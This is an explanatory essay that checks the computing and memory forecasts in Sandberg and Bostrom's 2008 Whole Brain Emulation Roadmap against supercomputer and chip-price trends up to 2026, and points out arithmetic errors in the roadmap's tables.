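# The 2008 Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap's computing forecasts, checked against actual hardware

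## How much computing power and memory each level of detail needs

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular brain as software. A scanner would record the brain's structure in fine detail, and a computer would run a model faithful enough to behave essentially like the original. Science fiction usually calls this "uploading". *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out what the technology would require from microscopy, image analysis, neuroscience and computing.

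The roadmap grew out of a workshop held on 26 and 27 May 2007 by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. Specialists in computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing, nanotechnology and neurobiology attended, and the text combines a paper circulated among them with additions they proposed. It does not cover ethics or the theory of mind. Sandberg and Bostrom called it a first draft for others to correct, and they wanted a design whose assumptions experiments could refute. They considered computer hardware one of the easier parts to extrapolate, because mass markets pay for better computers whether or not anybody wants to emulate a brain. They first estimated how much hardware emulating a human brain would need, then forecast when that much would become affordable.

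An emulation, as the term is used here, reproduces both a system's outward results and the internal causes and effects that produce them, at a chosen level of detail. A simulation reproduces only the results. For example, a program that emulates an old computer copies the contents of its memory and the workings of its processor, but ignores the voltages in its circuits. Nobody yet knows which details of a brain an emulation must copy and which it can ignore.

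FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second, measures processing power by counting operations such as addition and multiplication on numbers with a fractional part. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ FLOPS and an exaflop is 10¹⁸. Working memory (RAM) holds the data that processors are using at the moment, whereas disc storage is cheaper, much slower, and keeps its contents when the power is off. An emulation would probably have to update most of its data at every step, so working memory matters most for running one. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but Sandberg and Bostrom use the name more loosely, for exponential growth in computing power per dollar.

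### The eleven levels

A human brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons, nerve cells that send one another brief electrical pulses ("spikes") across junctions called synapses. Spikes depend on many chemical processes, which in turn depend on individual molecules. Emulation is practical only if the software can ignore details below some level. This requires what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that at some level the larger and slower behaviour is insensitive to the smaller and faster details. Lasers have this property, since physicists can predict the growth and decay of the light without following each atom, but turbulent fluids don't. Emulation is infeasible by the roadmap's criteria if brains lack it too.

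The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail at which an emulation might stop, adapted from a hierarchy proposed by John Fiala, a workshop participant. The three coarsest levels don't represent individual neurons. Level 1 consists of abstract information-processing modules, level 2 of brain regions and the connections between them, and level 3 of populations of neurons whose activity the model averages over time.

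Level 4, the spiking neural network, is the first level to include every neuron and every connection. Each neuron is typically a single unit that adds up its inputs and fires when the sum passes a threshold. The model tracks the neuron's firing state and the changing state of its synapses, but it doesn't represent the neuron's shape, so it makes no difference where on the cell an input arrives.

Level 5, electrophysiology, is the first to model a neuron's shape. The modeller divides each neuron into compartments small enough to treat as having a single voltage, and computes the currents through each compartment's ion channels, the pores in the cell membrane. A common guideline is to make each compartment a tenth to a twentieth of the distance over which a voltage fades along the fibre, so that neighbouring compartments differ in voltage by only about 5%. In heavily branching cells, the stretches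 between branches are so short that compartments must be 10 micrometres or less. Sandberg and Bostrom use the number of synapses as a rough guide to the number of compartments, which gives about 10⁴ per neuron and 10¹⁵ for the brain. One reason to include this detail is that a neuron's branches can combine their inputs nonlinearly, so a single cell may act as a small network.

At level 6, the metabolome, the model also stores the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules in each compartment, and the roadmap allows for a hundred of these concentrations. This chemistry changes how neurons respond over periods from less than a millisecond to weeks, and much of learning depends on it.

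Level 7 adds proteins and gene expression, level 8 adds the states of protein complexes, and level 9 adds the locations of those complexes in the cell. Level 10 tracks individual molecules instead of concentrations, about 10²⁵ of them, each with a type, position, velocity and state. Level 11 is quantum mechanics, and Sandberg and Bostrom give no processing or memory total for it.

Models further down the list need more computing power but less understanding of how the brain works. The mechanics of molecules is well understood, but simulating a brain at that level would take an enormous amount of computing power. A level 1 model might need very little, but someone would first have to work out what the brain's modules compute.

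An informal poll at the workshop produced a rough consensus for levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought that an early emulation might need elements of levels 8 or 9, although most of a mature one could run at level 4 or 5 once researchers knew what they could leave out. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum for capturing what is specific to an individual brain, and that level 6 or finer was probably necessary to capture everything that ion channels, internal signalling molecules and randomness at the synapse contribute to the computation. Other participants put the minimum for individual properties at level 5. The acknowledgements name thirteen workshop participants, so the poll reflects the views of a small, self-selected group. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) still describes the necessary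 level of biological detail as unknown, and hardware requirements as radically uncertain for that reason.

### The demand formula

For each level the calculation is a multiplication:

processing demand (FLOPS) = number of entities × operations per entity per time step × time steps per second

memory (bytes) = number of entities × bytes per entity

An entity is whatever the level has most of: connections, compartments, chemical concentrations or molecules. Neurons are too few to matter much. The time step is the simulated time between two updates, and it depends on the fastest process in the model. Some synapses strengthen or weaken according to the order in which two spikes arrive, and they are sensitive to timing differences of less than 5 milliseconds. From such evidence, Sandberg and Bostrom judge that an emulation needs a time resolution finer than a limit somewhere between 0.4 and 1.4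 milliseconds. Level 4 has a step of 1 millisecond, which is within that range and might be slightly too coarse. Level 5 has 10,000 steps per second because ion channels open in about 0.1 milliseconds. Level 10 has a step of a femtosecond, or 10⁻¹⁵ seconds.

The table gives the roadmap's figures for a whole human brain, as printed.

| Level | Entities | Operations per entity per step | Steps per second | Processing (FLOPS) | Bytes per entity | Memory (terabytes) |
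|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Neuron populations | 10¹³ connections | 1 | 10² | 10¹⁵ | 5 | 50 |
| 4 Spiking network | 10¹⁵ connections | 10 | 10³ | 10¹⁸ | 8 | 8,000 |
| 5 Electrophysiology | 10¹⁵ compartments with 10 variables each | 10³ per millisecond | 10⁴ | 10²² | 10 | 10,000 |
| 6 Metabolome | 10¹⁸ (10¹⁶ compartments × 10² metabolites) | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ | 1 | 10⁶ |
| 7 Proteome | 10¹⁹ | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁶ | 1 | 10⁷ |
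| 8 States of protein complexes | 10²⁰ | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁷ | 1 | 10⁸ |
| 9 Distribution of complexes | 10²¹ | 10³ | 10⁶ | 10³⁰ | 1 | 10⁹ |
| 10 Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 10³ | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ | 31 | 3.1×10¹⁴ |

These figures assume that the emulation runs in real time, simulating one second of brain activity per second. An emulation that runs a thousand times slower needs a thousandth of the processing power but the same amount of memory. The figures leave out the simulated body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing environment would take several hundred teraflops (10¹² FLOPS each), which is close to the processing power needed for level 3 but negligible from level 4 on. They scale the requirements for other animals by the number of synapses. A macaque has 14% of the human total, a cat 3% and a mouse 0.1%, so a mouse at level 4 would need about 10¹⁵ FLOPS.

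Between levels 4 and 6, the range that the workshop favoured, processing demand rises by a factor of ten million and memory by a factor of 125. Nearly all of the memory increase comes at level 6. From level 4 to level 5, processing rises by a factor of 10,000 and memory by a factor of only 1.25. Memory grows so little because, in the roadmap's estimates, level 5 has about as many compartments as level 4 has connections, and each compartment takes ten bytes compared with eight for a connection. Processing grows much more because a compartment needs far more arithmetic than a connection, and needs it more often.

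Some of the memory figures look too low. Level 4 reserves four bytes to record where a connection leads, but four bytes can distinguish only about 4.3 billion destinations, and labelling 100 billion neurons individually would take five. Level 5 stores each variable in a single byte, which allows only 256 different values for a voltage; 32-bit numbers would take four times the space. Its ten bytes per compartment also have to include the list of neighbouring compartments, which Sandberg and Bostrom elsewhere say each compartment must store. Corrections like these might multiply the totals by about five, which is much less than the gap between levels 5 and 6.

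### Where the operation counts come from

The roadmap's figures for the computation needed to simulate a neuron come from Izhikevich's *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (2004), which compares eleven mathematical models. Izhikevich listed twenty behaviours of real neurons, such as firing in bursts or firing more slowly as a stimulus continues, and checked which ones each model could reproduce. He then counted the floating-point operations each model needs to simulate one millisecond, using a simple integration method and a time step short enough for reasonable accuracy.

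The integrate-and-fire neuron, which sums its inputs, leaks a little and fires at a fixed threshold, needs the fewest operations. Each one-millisecond step takes five, counting one comparison. But it reproduces very few of the twenty behaviours, and Izhikevich advised against using it in simulations. The Hodgkin–Huxley model of 1952 needs the most operations. Its four equations describe how sodium and potassium currents produce a spike, and it needs a step of 0.1 milliseconds because it traces the spike's shape. Each step takes 120 operations (assuming an exponential takes only ten), so a millisecond takes 1,200. Izhikevich's own model, two equations and a reset rule, needs 13 operations per millisecond and can reproduce all twenty behaviours.

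Sandberg and Bostrom thought that last result might allow about a hundredfold reduction in computation while preserving most of the neuron's behaviour. Later work makes this look doubtful. Skocik and Long (2014), in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, found that when each model uses a time step short enough for accurate solutions, the Hodgkin–Huxley and Izhikevich models need about the same amount of computation, and integrate-and-fire still needs the least. The estimate of roughly a thousand operations per millisecond for Hodgkin–Huxley has held up better, as Zanichelli and colleagues give a range from a few hundred to well over a thousand.

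Izhikevich's numbers cover only the cell body, while the roadmap also has to account for synapses and branches. For level 5, Sandberg and Bostrom assume that each compartment takes about as much computation as one of Izhikevich's whole neurons, so a many-compartment neuron takes three to four orders of magnitude more computation than a single-point neuron. That seems reasonable as a first approximation, since the same type of equation applies to each compartment.

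The level 4 figure of ten operations is harder to trace. It resembles Izhikevich's operation counts for simple spiking neurons, but the roadmap applies it to each of 10¹⁵ connections, not to each of 10¹¹ neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that synapses dominate the load because they are so numerous. But updating every synapse every millisecond is an inefficient way to run a spiking network, and they quote a more efficient method from a 2007 review of simulators by Brette and colleagues, which updates each neuron at every step but a synapse only when a spike crosses it. With 10¹¹ neurons, ten operations per update, 10,000 synapses per neuron and one spike per second, the neurons need 10¹⁵ FLOPS and the synapses between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶, two orders of magnitude or more below the roadmap's figure. Faster firing would raise the synaptic part in proportion. This method requires synapses simple enough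 that the program can calculate, when a spike arrives, everything that has happened since the last one. Synapses with elaborate chemistry would need regular updates, which would justify the larger figure.

Older estimates in the roadmap's appendix for this type of model also tend to fall below 10¹⁸, so the level 4 estimate is on the cautious side. In 1999, for instance, the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated 2×10¹⁶ calculations per second, assuming 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection.

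From level 6 down, the operation counts are little more than placeholders. Every row assumes 10³ operations per entity, and the roadmap gives no derivation for that number. Those thousand operations cover a millisecond of a compartment with all ten of its variables at level 5, but only one time step of one chemical at level 6. The number of compartments also rises from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ between the two levels without explanation, which raises both processing and memory tenfold at levels 6 to 9. The whole model also uses a single time step, although Sandberg and Bostrom note that gene expression takes minutes to hours and could have a much longer one. An efficient program would update slow chemistry rarely. These choices mostly increase the estimated demand, so the rows for levels 6 to 9 are probably better read as generous allowances than as central estimates.

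Level 10 needs 10⁴³ FLOPS, far more than the less detailed levels, because it involves updating 10²⁵ molecules 10¹⁵ times a second. In the appendix, Sandberg and Bostrom also assign to level 10 an estimate of 10²⁸ FLOPS. That estimate is fifteen orders of magnitude lower because its originator counted only the nanosecond-scale switching of microtubules (structural filaments inside cells). Zanichelli and colleagues consider atom-by-atom simulation of even one neuron unrealistic over any useful length of time, and expect it to be useful mainly for supplying measurements for coarser models.

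### Rows that do not multiply out

Most of the printed totals match their inputs, but the processing totals for levels 4 and 5 do not. Workshop participants were most interested in these two levels.

The roadmap lists 10¹⁸ FLOPS for level 4, but 10¹⁵ connections × 10 operations per connection × 10³ steps per second is 10¹⁹. The total would be 10¹⁸ with one operation per connection, or with 10¹⁴ connections, which the roadmap gives elsewhere as a lower bound on the number of synaptic strengths in the brain. The text does not make clear which figure is wrong.

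The roadmap's level 5 figure of 10²² FLOPS is ten times too high because it counts time steps twice. The roadmap assumes 10³ operations per millisecond for each compartment, which is Izhikevich's Hodgkin–Huxley figure of 1,200, rounded. That figure already includes the ten time steps in each millisecond, but the roadmap multiplies it by the 10⁴ time steps in a second instead of the 10³ milliseconds. With 10¹⁵ compartments, the demand should be 10¹⁵ × 10³ × 10³ = 10²¹ FLOPS. Starting from Izhikevich's 120 operations per time step gives 1.2×10²¹, which confirms the lower figure.

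The same model appears in the appendix of older estimates, as the last entry, with no outside author. The entry assumes 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ compartments each, and every compartment runs the Hodgkin–Huxley equations at "1200 FLOPS", for a total of 1.2×10¹⁸. This time the total is a thousand times too low, because the Roadmap counts the 1,200 operations as simulating a second when they simulate only a millisecond. Izhikevich may have contributed to the mistake by using "FLOPS", which usually means operations per second, for a plain count of operations. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) converts the figure correctly, to about 1.2×10⁶ FLOPS for one Hodgkin–Huxley neuron.

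The roadmap gives two totals for nearly the same model, 10²² and 1.2×10¹⁸ FLOPS, and both come to about 10²¹ after correction. By the roadmap's own inputs, a brain with full electrophysiology therefore needs about a thousand times the computing power of a one-exaflop machine, which would be roughly enough if the appendix figure of 1.2×10¹⁸ were right.

The memory figure in that appendix entry has a much larger error. Fourteen bytes for each of 10¹⁵ compartments is 1.12×10¹⁷ bits, but the printed figure is 1.12×10²⁸. That is too large by a factor of 10¹¹, the number of neurons, which suggests that someone multiplied by it a second time. The printed figure is larger than even the storage the roadmap allows for recording every molecule in the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues cite it as the upper end of the roadmap's storage estimates. The roadmap's main memory table does not depend on it.

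Sandberg and Bostrom describe all their inputs as order-of-magnitude guesses and say that another factor of ten adds only "circa 5 years" to the date at which an emulation becomes affordable. By that estimate, correcting the tenfold errors delays level 4 by about five years and brings level 5 forward by about five. If the unexplained 10³ at levels 6 to 8 is also the processing needed per millisecond, those totals are ten times too high as well. These errors have little effect on the overall uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which level of detail an emulation needs. But correcting them narrows the gap between levels 4 and 5. Adding full electrophysiology to a spiking network then multiplies the processing demand by 100, not by 10,000 as in the printed table, and the extra wait falls from about twenty years to about ten.

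## From computing demand to a calendar date

To turn a demand figure into a date, a forecaster projects the price of computing forward to the year when the required amount fits a chosen budget. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had been doing this for brains since the 1970s. His *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. About ten times a second, the retina sends the brain about a million signals, each marking an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. A vision program needed about 100 instructions to compute one signal. Matching the retina therefore takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina,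 which gives 10⁸ MIPS for the whole brain.

Moravec then extended the price trend and concluded that a machine with this much power would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. He expected supercomputers to reach that power within a decade, but he didn't think anyone would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars for work that any human could do.

The target depends heavily on how one scales up from the retina. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled that in the mid-1980s he had scaled by the number of neurons and got 10¹³ operations per second. Scaling by volume raised this to 10¹⁴, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. The date hardly changed, because computing had also become cheaper faster than he had assumed. He put the $1,000 machine at about 2030.

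Moravec's figure is for efficient programs that do the same job as groups of about a thousand neurons. He thought it was probably too low for simulating the neurons themselves, which most of the roadmap's levels require. Sandberg and Bostrom kept his method but replaced his single figure with a separate computing demand for each level. They also fixed the budget at $1 million, which is closer to the price of research equipment than to that of a household robot's brain.

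### The price trends

Sandberg and Bostrom fitted exponential curves to historical data and described each by its decade time, the number of years a quantity takes to grow tenfold. They adjusted prices to 2007 dollars. For processing they used two trends, a cautious one from ordinary computers and an optimistic one from supercomputers.

The commodity estimate starts from the instructions per second that a dollar buys, which had grown tenfold every 5.6 years. Emulation mostly needs floating-point arithmetic, and FLOPS had grown a little more slowly than MIPS, so the formula includes a factor of 0.88. With t as the calendar year and MFLOPS as millions of FLOPS, it is:

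MFLOPS per dollar = 2.33 × 10^(0.88(t − 2007)/5.6)

The resulting decade time is 5.6/0.88, or about 6.4 years.

The supercomputer estimate starts from Roadrunner, a machine at Los Alamos National Laboratory that was the fastest in the world in June 2008. It reached 1.026 petaflops and cost roughly $100 million, or 10.26 MFLOPS per dollar:

MFLOPS per dollar = 10.26 × 10^((t − 2008)/3.7)

The decade time of 3.7 years comes from TOP500, a list of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers ranked by Linpack, a benchmark of floating-point arithmetic. TOP500 doesn't list prices, so the formula assumes that performance per dollar grew as fast as performance, which is true only if the machines didn't get more expensive. Sandberg and Bostrom think supercomputers improved so fast partly because the number of processors in them kept growing. Extra processors usually cost extra money, so 3.7 years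 is probably too short for a price trend. Sandberg and Bostrom put the uncertainty in this formula at a factor of ten or more in any given year.

Working memory per dollar grew tenfold every 4.8 years. The appendix has no formula for this growth, but the printed dates imply that $1 million bought roughly 40 terabytes in 2008.

The table shows the earliest year in which $1 million buys enough hardware to emulate a human brain in real time. The first three columns of dates come from the roadmap. The last is recalculated from the supercomputer formula, for reasons explained below.

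| Level | Memory | Processing, commodity estimate | Processing, supercomputer estimate as printed | Processing, supercomputer formula at $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Neuron populations | Present (2008) | 2023 | 2008 | 2015 |
| 4 Spiking network | 2019 | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
| 5 Electrophysiology | 2019 | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
| 6 Metabolome | 2029 | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 |
| 7 Proteome | 2034 | 2093 | 2048 | 2056 |
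| 8 States of protein complexes | 2038 | 2100 | 2052 | 2059 |
| 9 Distribution of complexes | 2043 | 2119 | 2063 | 2070 |
| 10 Single molecules | 2069 | 2201 | 2111 | 2118 |

An emulation needs both memory and processing, so its forecast date is the later of the two, which is almost always the processing date. Multiplying the memory totals by five, to allow for the undersized entries at levels 4 and 5, would delay the memory dates by only about three years.

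Level 4 illustrates how the dates in the commodity column are calculated. The demand is 10¹⁸ FLOPS, or 10¹² MFLOPS, so a budget of $1 million requires 10⁶ MFLOPS per dollar. Ordinary computers provided 2.33 MFLOPS per dollar in 2007, which leaves log₁₀(10⁶/2.33) = 5.63 tenfold improvements. At 6.36 years each, these take 35.8 years, giving a date of late 2042. The same calculation reproduces the rest of the column if the fraction of a year is dropped.

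A single year suggests more precision than the data support. When Sandberg and Bostrom fitted the MIPS trend to twenty-year periods, the decade time ranged from 3.5 to 8.7 years. With those two values, the formula gives 2029 and 2062 for level 4. They also fitted Linpack performance per dollar without converting from MIPS and got a decade time of 7.7 years. With the same starting point, that would put level 4 at about 2050.

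### The million-dollar mismatch

The supercomputer column doesn't follow from its formula. At 10.26 MFLOPS per dollar, $1 million bought about 10¹³ FLOPS in 2008. Reaching 10¹⁸ takes log₁₀(10¹⁸/(1.026×10¹³)) = 4.99 tenfold improvements, or 18.5 years at 3.7 years each. The formula therefore gives 2026 for level 4, but the printed date is 2019.

Every printed date in the column fits a starting point of 1.026×10¹⁵ FLOPS in 2008, the performance of the entire Roadrunner supercomputer. Reaching level 4 from there takes 2.99 tenfold improvements, or 11.1 years. The column is labeled as being for a $1 million computer, but the calculation starts from one that cost about $100 million. Correcting this factor of 100 adds the time for two more tenfold improvements, or 7.4 years, to every date.

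Sandberg and Bostrom do not explain the gap. A footnote to the level 3 date of 2008 cites Roadrunner, so they probably used the machine's full performance and forgot to scale it to the budget. The cheaper systems in the appendix do not justify the printed dates either. Microwulf, a small cluster from 2007, cost $48 per gigaflop (10⁹ FLOPS). At that price, $1 million buys about 2×10¹³ FLOPS.

Another footnote mentions a debate about whether graphics chips should count as costing around $0.20 per gigaflop. At that price, $1 million would have bought 5×10¹⁵ FLOPS, more than Roadrunner had. But Sandberg and Bostrom treat this as a possible gain of several orders of magnitude if emulation software can use such chips, and they leave it out of the formula.

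The printed dates make more sense as a forecast for the world's largest machine, regardless of cost. Appendix B has a separate formula for the computer ranked 500th on TOP500, in which performance grows tenfold every 3.92 years. (Its unit should be MFLOPS, since as printed the formula gives only nine million operations per second.) By this formula, the 500th-ranked computer reaches 10¹⁸ FLOPS in 2027. Sandberg and Bostrom add that the most powerful machines are up to a hundred times as fast, so they could reach that level as early as 2019.

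The mistake also affects the Roadmap's adjustment for a "Manhattan project" with $1 billion to spend. The Roadmap subtracts 14.4 years from the memory dates, 19.1 from the commodity dates and 11.1 from the supercomputer dates. Each figure is the time needed for a thousandfold improvement, because $1 billion is a thousand times $1 million. But the supercomputer dates already assume about $100 million, so subtracting 11.1 years counts a factor of 100 twice. The adjustment should be 3.7 years, for the remaining factor of ten.

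This gives 2008 instead of 2015 for level 4, and 2022 instead of the formula's 2030 for level 5. The 2008 date can't be right at the roadmap's own prices, because $1 billion would have bought about ten Roadrunners that year, or 10¹⁶ FLOPS, a hundredth of the level 4 demand. The commodity adjustment doesn't have this problem and gives 2023 for a $1 billion level 4 machine.

For smaller brains, the Roadmap subtracts years from the human date based on the number of synapses. A mouse comes 19 years before a human on the commodity estimate and 11 years before on the supercomputer estimate. A level 4 mouse emulation for $1 million therefore falls in 2023 on the commodity estimate and, after the correction, in 2015 on the supercomputer estimate.

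The roadmap's own inputs imply totals of 10¹⁹ FLOPS for level 4 and 10²¹ for level 5, which shift the dates for human brain emulation again. With a budget of $1 million, the supercomputer formula then gives 2030 for level 4 and 2037 for level 5.

The corrected supercomputer dates are still consistent with the roadmap's main conclusion about hardware, that human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrophysiology is detailed enough. The commodity estimate never supported that conclusion for a budget of $1 million, and only barely supported it for $1 billion, with a date of 2049.

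### What the dates assume

Sandberg and Bostrom present these as the earliest possible years, based on order-of-magnitude estimates and the assumption that Moore's law continues unchanged. The dates also cover only hardware, and emulation would still require a scanned brain and a working model of its neurons.

Sandberg and Bostrom did not expect the trend to last forever. The semiconductor industry's own roadmap projected progress fairly confidently up to 2016 and listed the research problems the industry would have to solve to continue until 2022. Sandberg and Bostrom also cite a 2004 study by DeBenedictis, which identified heat as the main obstacle for massively parallel machines beyond the following 10 to 20 years and predicted that performance would end up between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ FLOPS. The computing demand for level 4 falls within that range. Level 5 fits only with the corrected total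 of 10²¹, and the finer levels exceed the range, so their dates depend on a successor to conventional chips.

Sandberg and Bostrom listed several candidates, including optical and superconducting computers. They argued that computing had already survived several changes of basic technology, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. They thought weaker demand or the rising cost of factories was more likely to end the growth than a physical limit. They also worried that consumer computing might trade processing power for lower energy use.

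The choice of level still affects the dates more than any of this. Level 9 needs fifteen orders of magnitude more processing than level 3, a gap that takes 55 years to close at the supercomputer rate and 95 at the commodity rate.

People who quote the roadmap often lose these distinctions. One account discussed on an internet forum gave 2019 for a spiking network and 2029 for a model that includes metabolites. A commenter pointed out that 2029 is the date for memory only, and that the date for processing is 2044. But the commenter also used the optimistic column and left out the commodity estimate of 2087.

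### The 2014 revision

Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) replaced the Roadmap's single dates with a probability distribution. The model generated 100,000 scenarios, drawing the uncertain inputs at random for each one, and counted how often each outcome occurred.

Each scenario draws a level of detail from a distribution centred on electrophysiology, with a standard deviation of one level, and uses the roadmap's processing demand for that level. It then draws a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with every order of magnitude equally likely. A projected price curve for computing gives the year in which that budget covers the demand. Sandberg credits the philosopher Toby Ord with suggesting this way of finding the earliest date.

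The curve is S-shaped, so growth eventually levels off. Sandberg fitted a new curve for each scenario, using a random sample of historical data. Each scenario also has random completion dates for scanning and neuroscience, counted from the start of a serious research effort that begins at some point within 30 years. Emulation arrives once computing, scanning and neuroscience are all ready.

In the scenarios where emulation arrives, the median arrival year is 2064, and half of the arrivals fall between 2053 and 2080. The probability of arrival before 2040 is 2.4%. Hardware is the last obstacle in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In 20% of scenarios, computers never become powerful enough.

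These numbers depend strongly on the price curve. With an older dataset the median is 2059, but hardware never suffices in 51% of scenarios. Replacing the S-curve with a plain exponential delays the median by half a century, to 2115, even though an exponential has no ceiling. This is because an S-curve can fit the rapid progress after 2000, whereas a single exponential has to average it with the slower decades before.

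The units may also be wrong. Sandberg writes that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10²⁷ MIPS, which he equates roughly with the proteome level, but the roadmap's figure for that level is 10²⁶ FLOPS. He may have only mislabeled the unit. If FLOPS figures were entered into the model as MIPS, however, it overstated the demand about a millionfold and its hardware dates are too late.

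Sandberg asks readers to take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", since many of the inputs are his own guesses. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports his median date as a 50% probability of emulation by 2064 and attributes it to the 2008 roadmap, which contains no such probability. The 2026 paper also omits that his median assumes emulation will eventually be achieved.

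### A rule for scoring the dates

The roadmap's dates are easier to score than the 2014 distribution, because several have already passed. For processing at $1 million, the dates have passed for level 3 on both estimates and for level 4 on the supercomputer estimate, whether one uses the printed date of 2019 or the recalculated 2026. For memory, the dates have passed for levels 3, 4 and 5.

The supercomputer column's heading gives one budget, but its arithmetic uses another, so each date due by December 2026 needs two tests. The first is whether the largest machine in existence met the demand by that year, and the second is whether hardware costing $1 million in 2007 dollars did. A forecast that passes only the first test was right about the growth of supercomputers but wrong about the price of an emulation.

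## Processing power since 2008: supercomputers, chip prices and energy

Roadrunner reached 1.026×10¹⁵ FLOPS in June 2008, as TOP500's *Highlights* (2008) confirms. A footnote in the roadmap gives 1.7 petaflops, which exceeds the machine's theoretical peak. At tenfold growth every 3.7 years, the largest machine should have reached 10¹⁸ FLOPS, the requirement printed in the roadmap for level 4, in the middle of 2019. The first machine on the TOP500 list to reach it was Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, with 1.102×10¹⁸ FLOPS in *Highlights* (2022), three years later than that growth rate implied.

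The true delay may be nearer two years, because some owners never submit their machines to the TOP500. When Frontier took first place, insideHPC's *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List* (2022) noted that China by many accounts already had two exascale systems, one running for more than a year. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer* names two such machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, which appeared in scientific papers but never on the list.

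Since Frontier, the largest machines have fallen much further behind the forecast. The fastest machine in November 2026 is LineShine, in Shenzhen, at 2.198×10¹⁸ FLOPS (TOP500, 2026). The 500th machine runs at 2.857×10¹⁵ FLOPS (翁, 2026, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*). The table compares both with the roadmap's growth rates.

| | June 2008 (FLOPS) | Projected for November 2026 | Actual | Shortfall | Decade time, roadmap | Decade time, realised |
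|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest machine | 1.026×10¹⁵ | 9.8×10¹⁹ | 2.198×10¹⁸ | 44 times | 3.7 years | 5.5 years |
| 500th machine | 9.0×10¹² | 4.5×10¹⁷ | 2.857×10¹⁵ | 160 times | 3.92 years | 7.4 years |

All 500 machines together have 19.57 exaflops, a fifth of what the roadmap's growth rate implied for the largest one alone. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed for the top machines being up to 100 times as powerful as the 500th, but the ratio was 114 in 2008 and is now about 770.

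Supercomputer performance growth has slowed sharply, which the realised averages don't show. From Roadrunner to Frontier, the record grew tenfold every 4.6 years. From Frontier to LineShine, which entered the list in June 2026, it only doubled in four years, a rate of tenfold every 13 years or so. One new machine could change that rate a lot, but performance growth for the 500th-ranked machine slowed just as much over the same period, which no single installation can explain.

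### Why growth slowed

For about three decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens if engineers divide every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor k. The current also falls by a factor of k, so the power, which is voltage times current, falls by a factor of k², as does the area. A square millimetre of chip therefore holds k² times as many transistors and gives off the same heat. Each transistor also switches k times faster. With k = 1.4, a typical step between chip generations, manufacturers got twice as many transistors running 40% faster, with no extra cooling.

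This stopped working because transistors leak. A little current flows through a transistor even when it is off, and the amount depends on its threshold voltage, the voltage at which it switches on. If the supply voltage falls, the threshold has to fall too, and each cut of roughly a tenth of a volt in the threshold multiplies the leakage about tenfold. By the mid-2000s leakage had become a large part of a chip's power consumption, and designers mostly stopped lowering the supply voltage at around one volt.

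With the voltage fixed, the energy per switching operation falls only by a factor of k, while the number of transistors per unit of area still rises by k². Heat per unit of area therefore grows by k at a constant clock speed, and by k² if the clock speeds up as before. *Thermodynamic Computing* (2019) dates the end of Dennard scaling to 2005, when cooling began to dominate the cost and performance of a system. Manufacturers responded by putting several processor cores on each chip, but this could not keep up with the old pace of doubling every 18 to 24 months.

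The problem did not show in supercomputers for a few years because their builders could add more chips. Builders also turned to accelerators, chips with many simple arithmetic units that do more calculations per watt than a general-purpose processor. By June 2026, 277 of the 500 listed machines used accelerators.

The rest of the speedup came from larger power budgets. Roadrunner drew 2.3 megawatts, according to the table published by TOP500 (2008), and LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). LineShine is about 2,140 times as fast as Roadrunner because it performs 119 times as many operations per joule and uses 18 times as much power. At Roadrunner's power budget, LineShine's technology would deliver only about 0.12 exaflops.

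Supercomputer growth slowed soon after Dennard scaling ended. The Next Platform, a trade publication, reported in 2019 that growth at the bottom of the list had flattened around the 2008 recession and stayed flat long after it ended. Growth in the combined performance of all 500 machines slowed in June 2013. Erich Strohmaier, one of the list's authors, attributed the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling. *Green HPC* (2024) found that growth after the slowdown was close to Moore's law, as one would expect if builders could no longer enlarge their machines as quickly. Sandberg and Bostrom had fitted their 3.7-year trend to data from 1993 to 2008, almost all of which predates the slowdown.

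The roadmap warned that growing parallelism might soon conflict with limits on energy, cooling and space, but it did not change its forecast dates to account for this. The largest machines are now at the bottom of the range in which DeBenedictis expected heat to prevent further growth. A machine with the computing power the roadmap's trend predicts for today would draw about 1.9 gigawatts at LineShine's efficiency.

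DeBenedictis was much too optimistic about cost, arguing that 5 to 8 teraflops per dollar per year was achievable, counting both electricity and a share of the purchase price. At LineShine's efficiency, running 5 teraflops for a year uses about 840 kilowatt-hours. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity alone costs $84.

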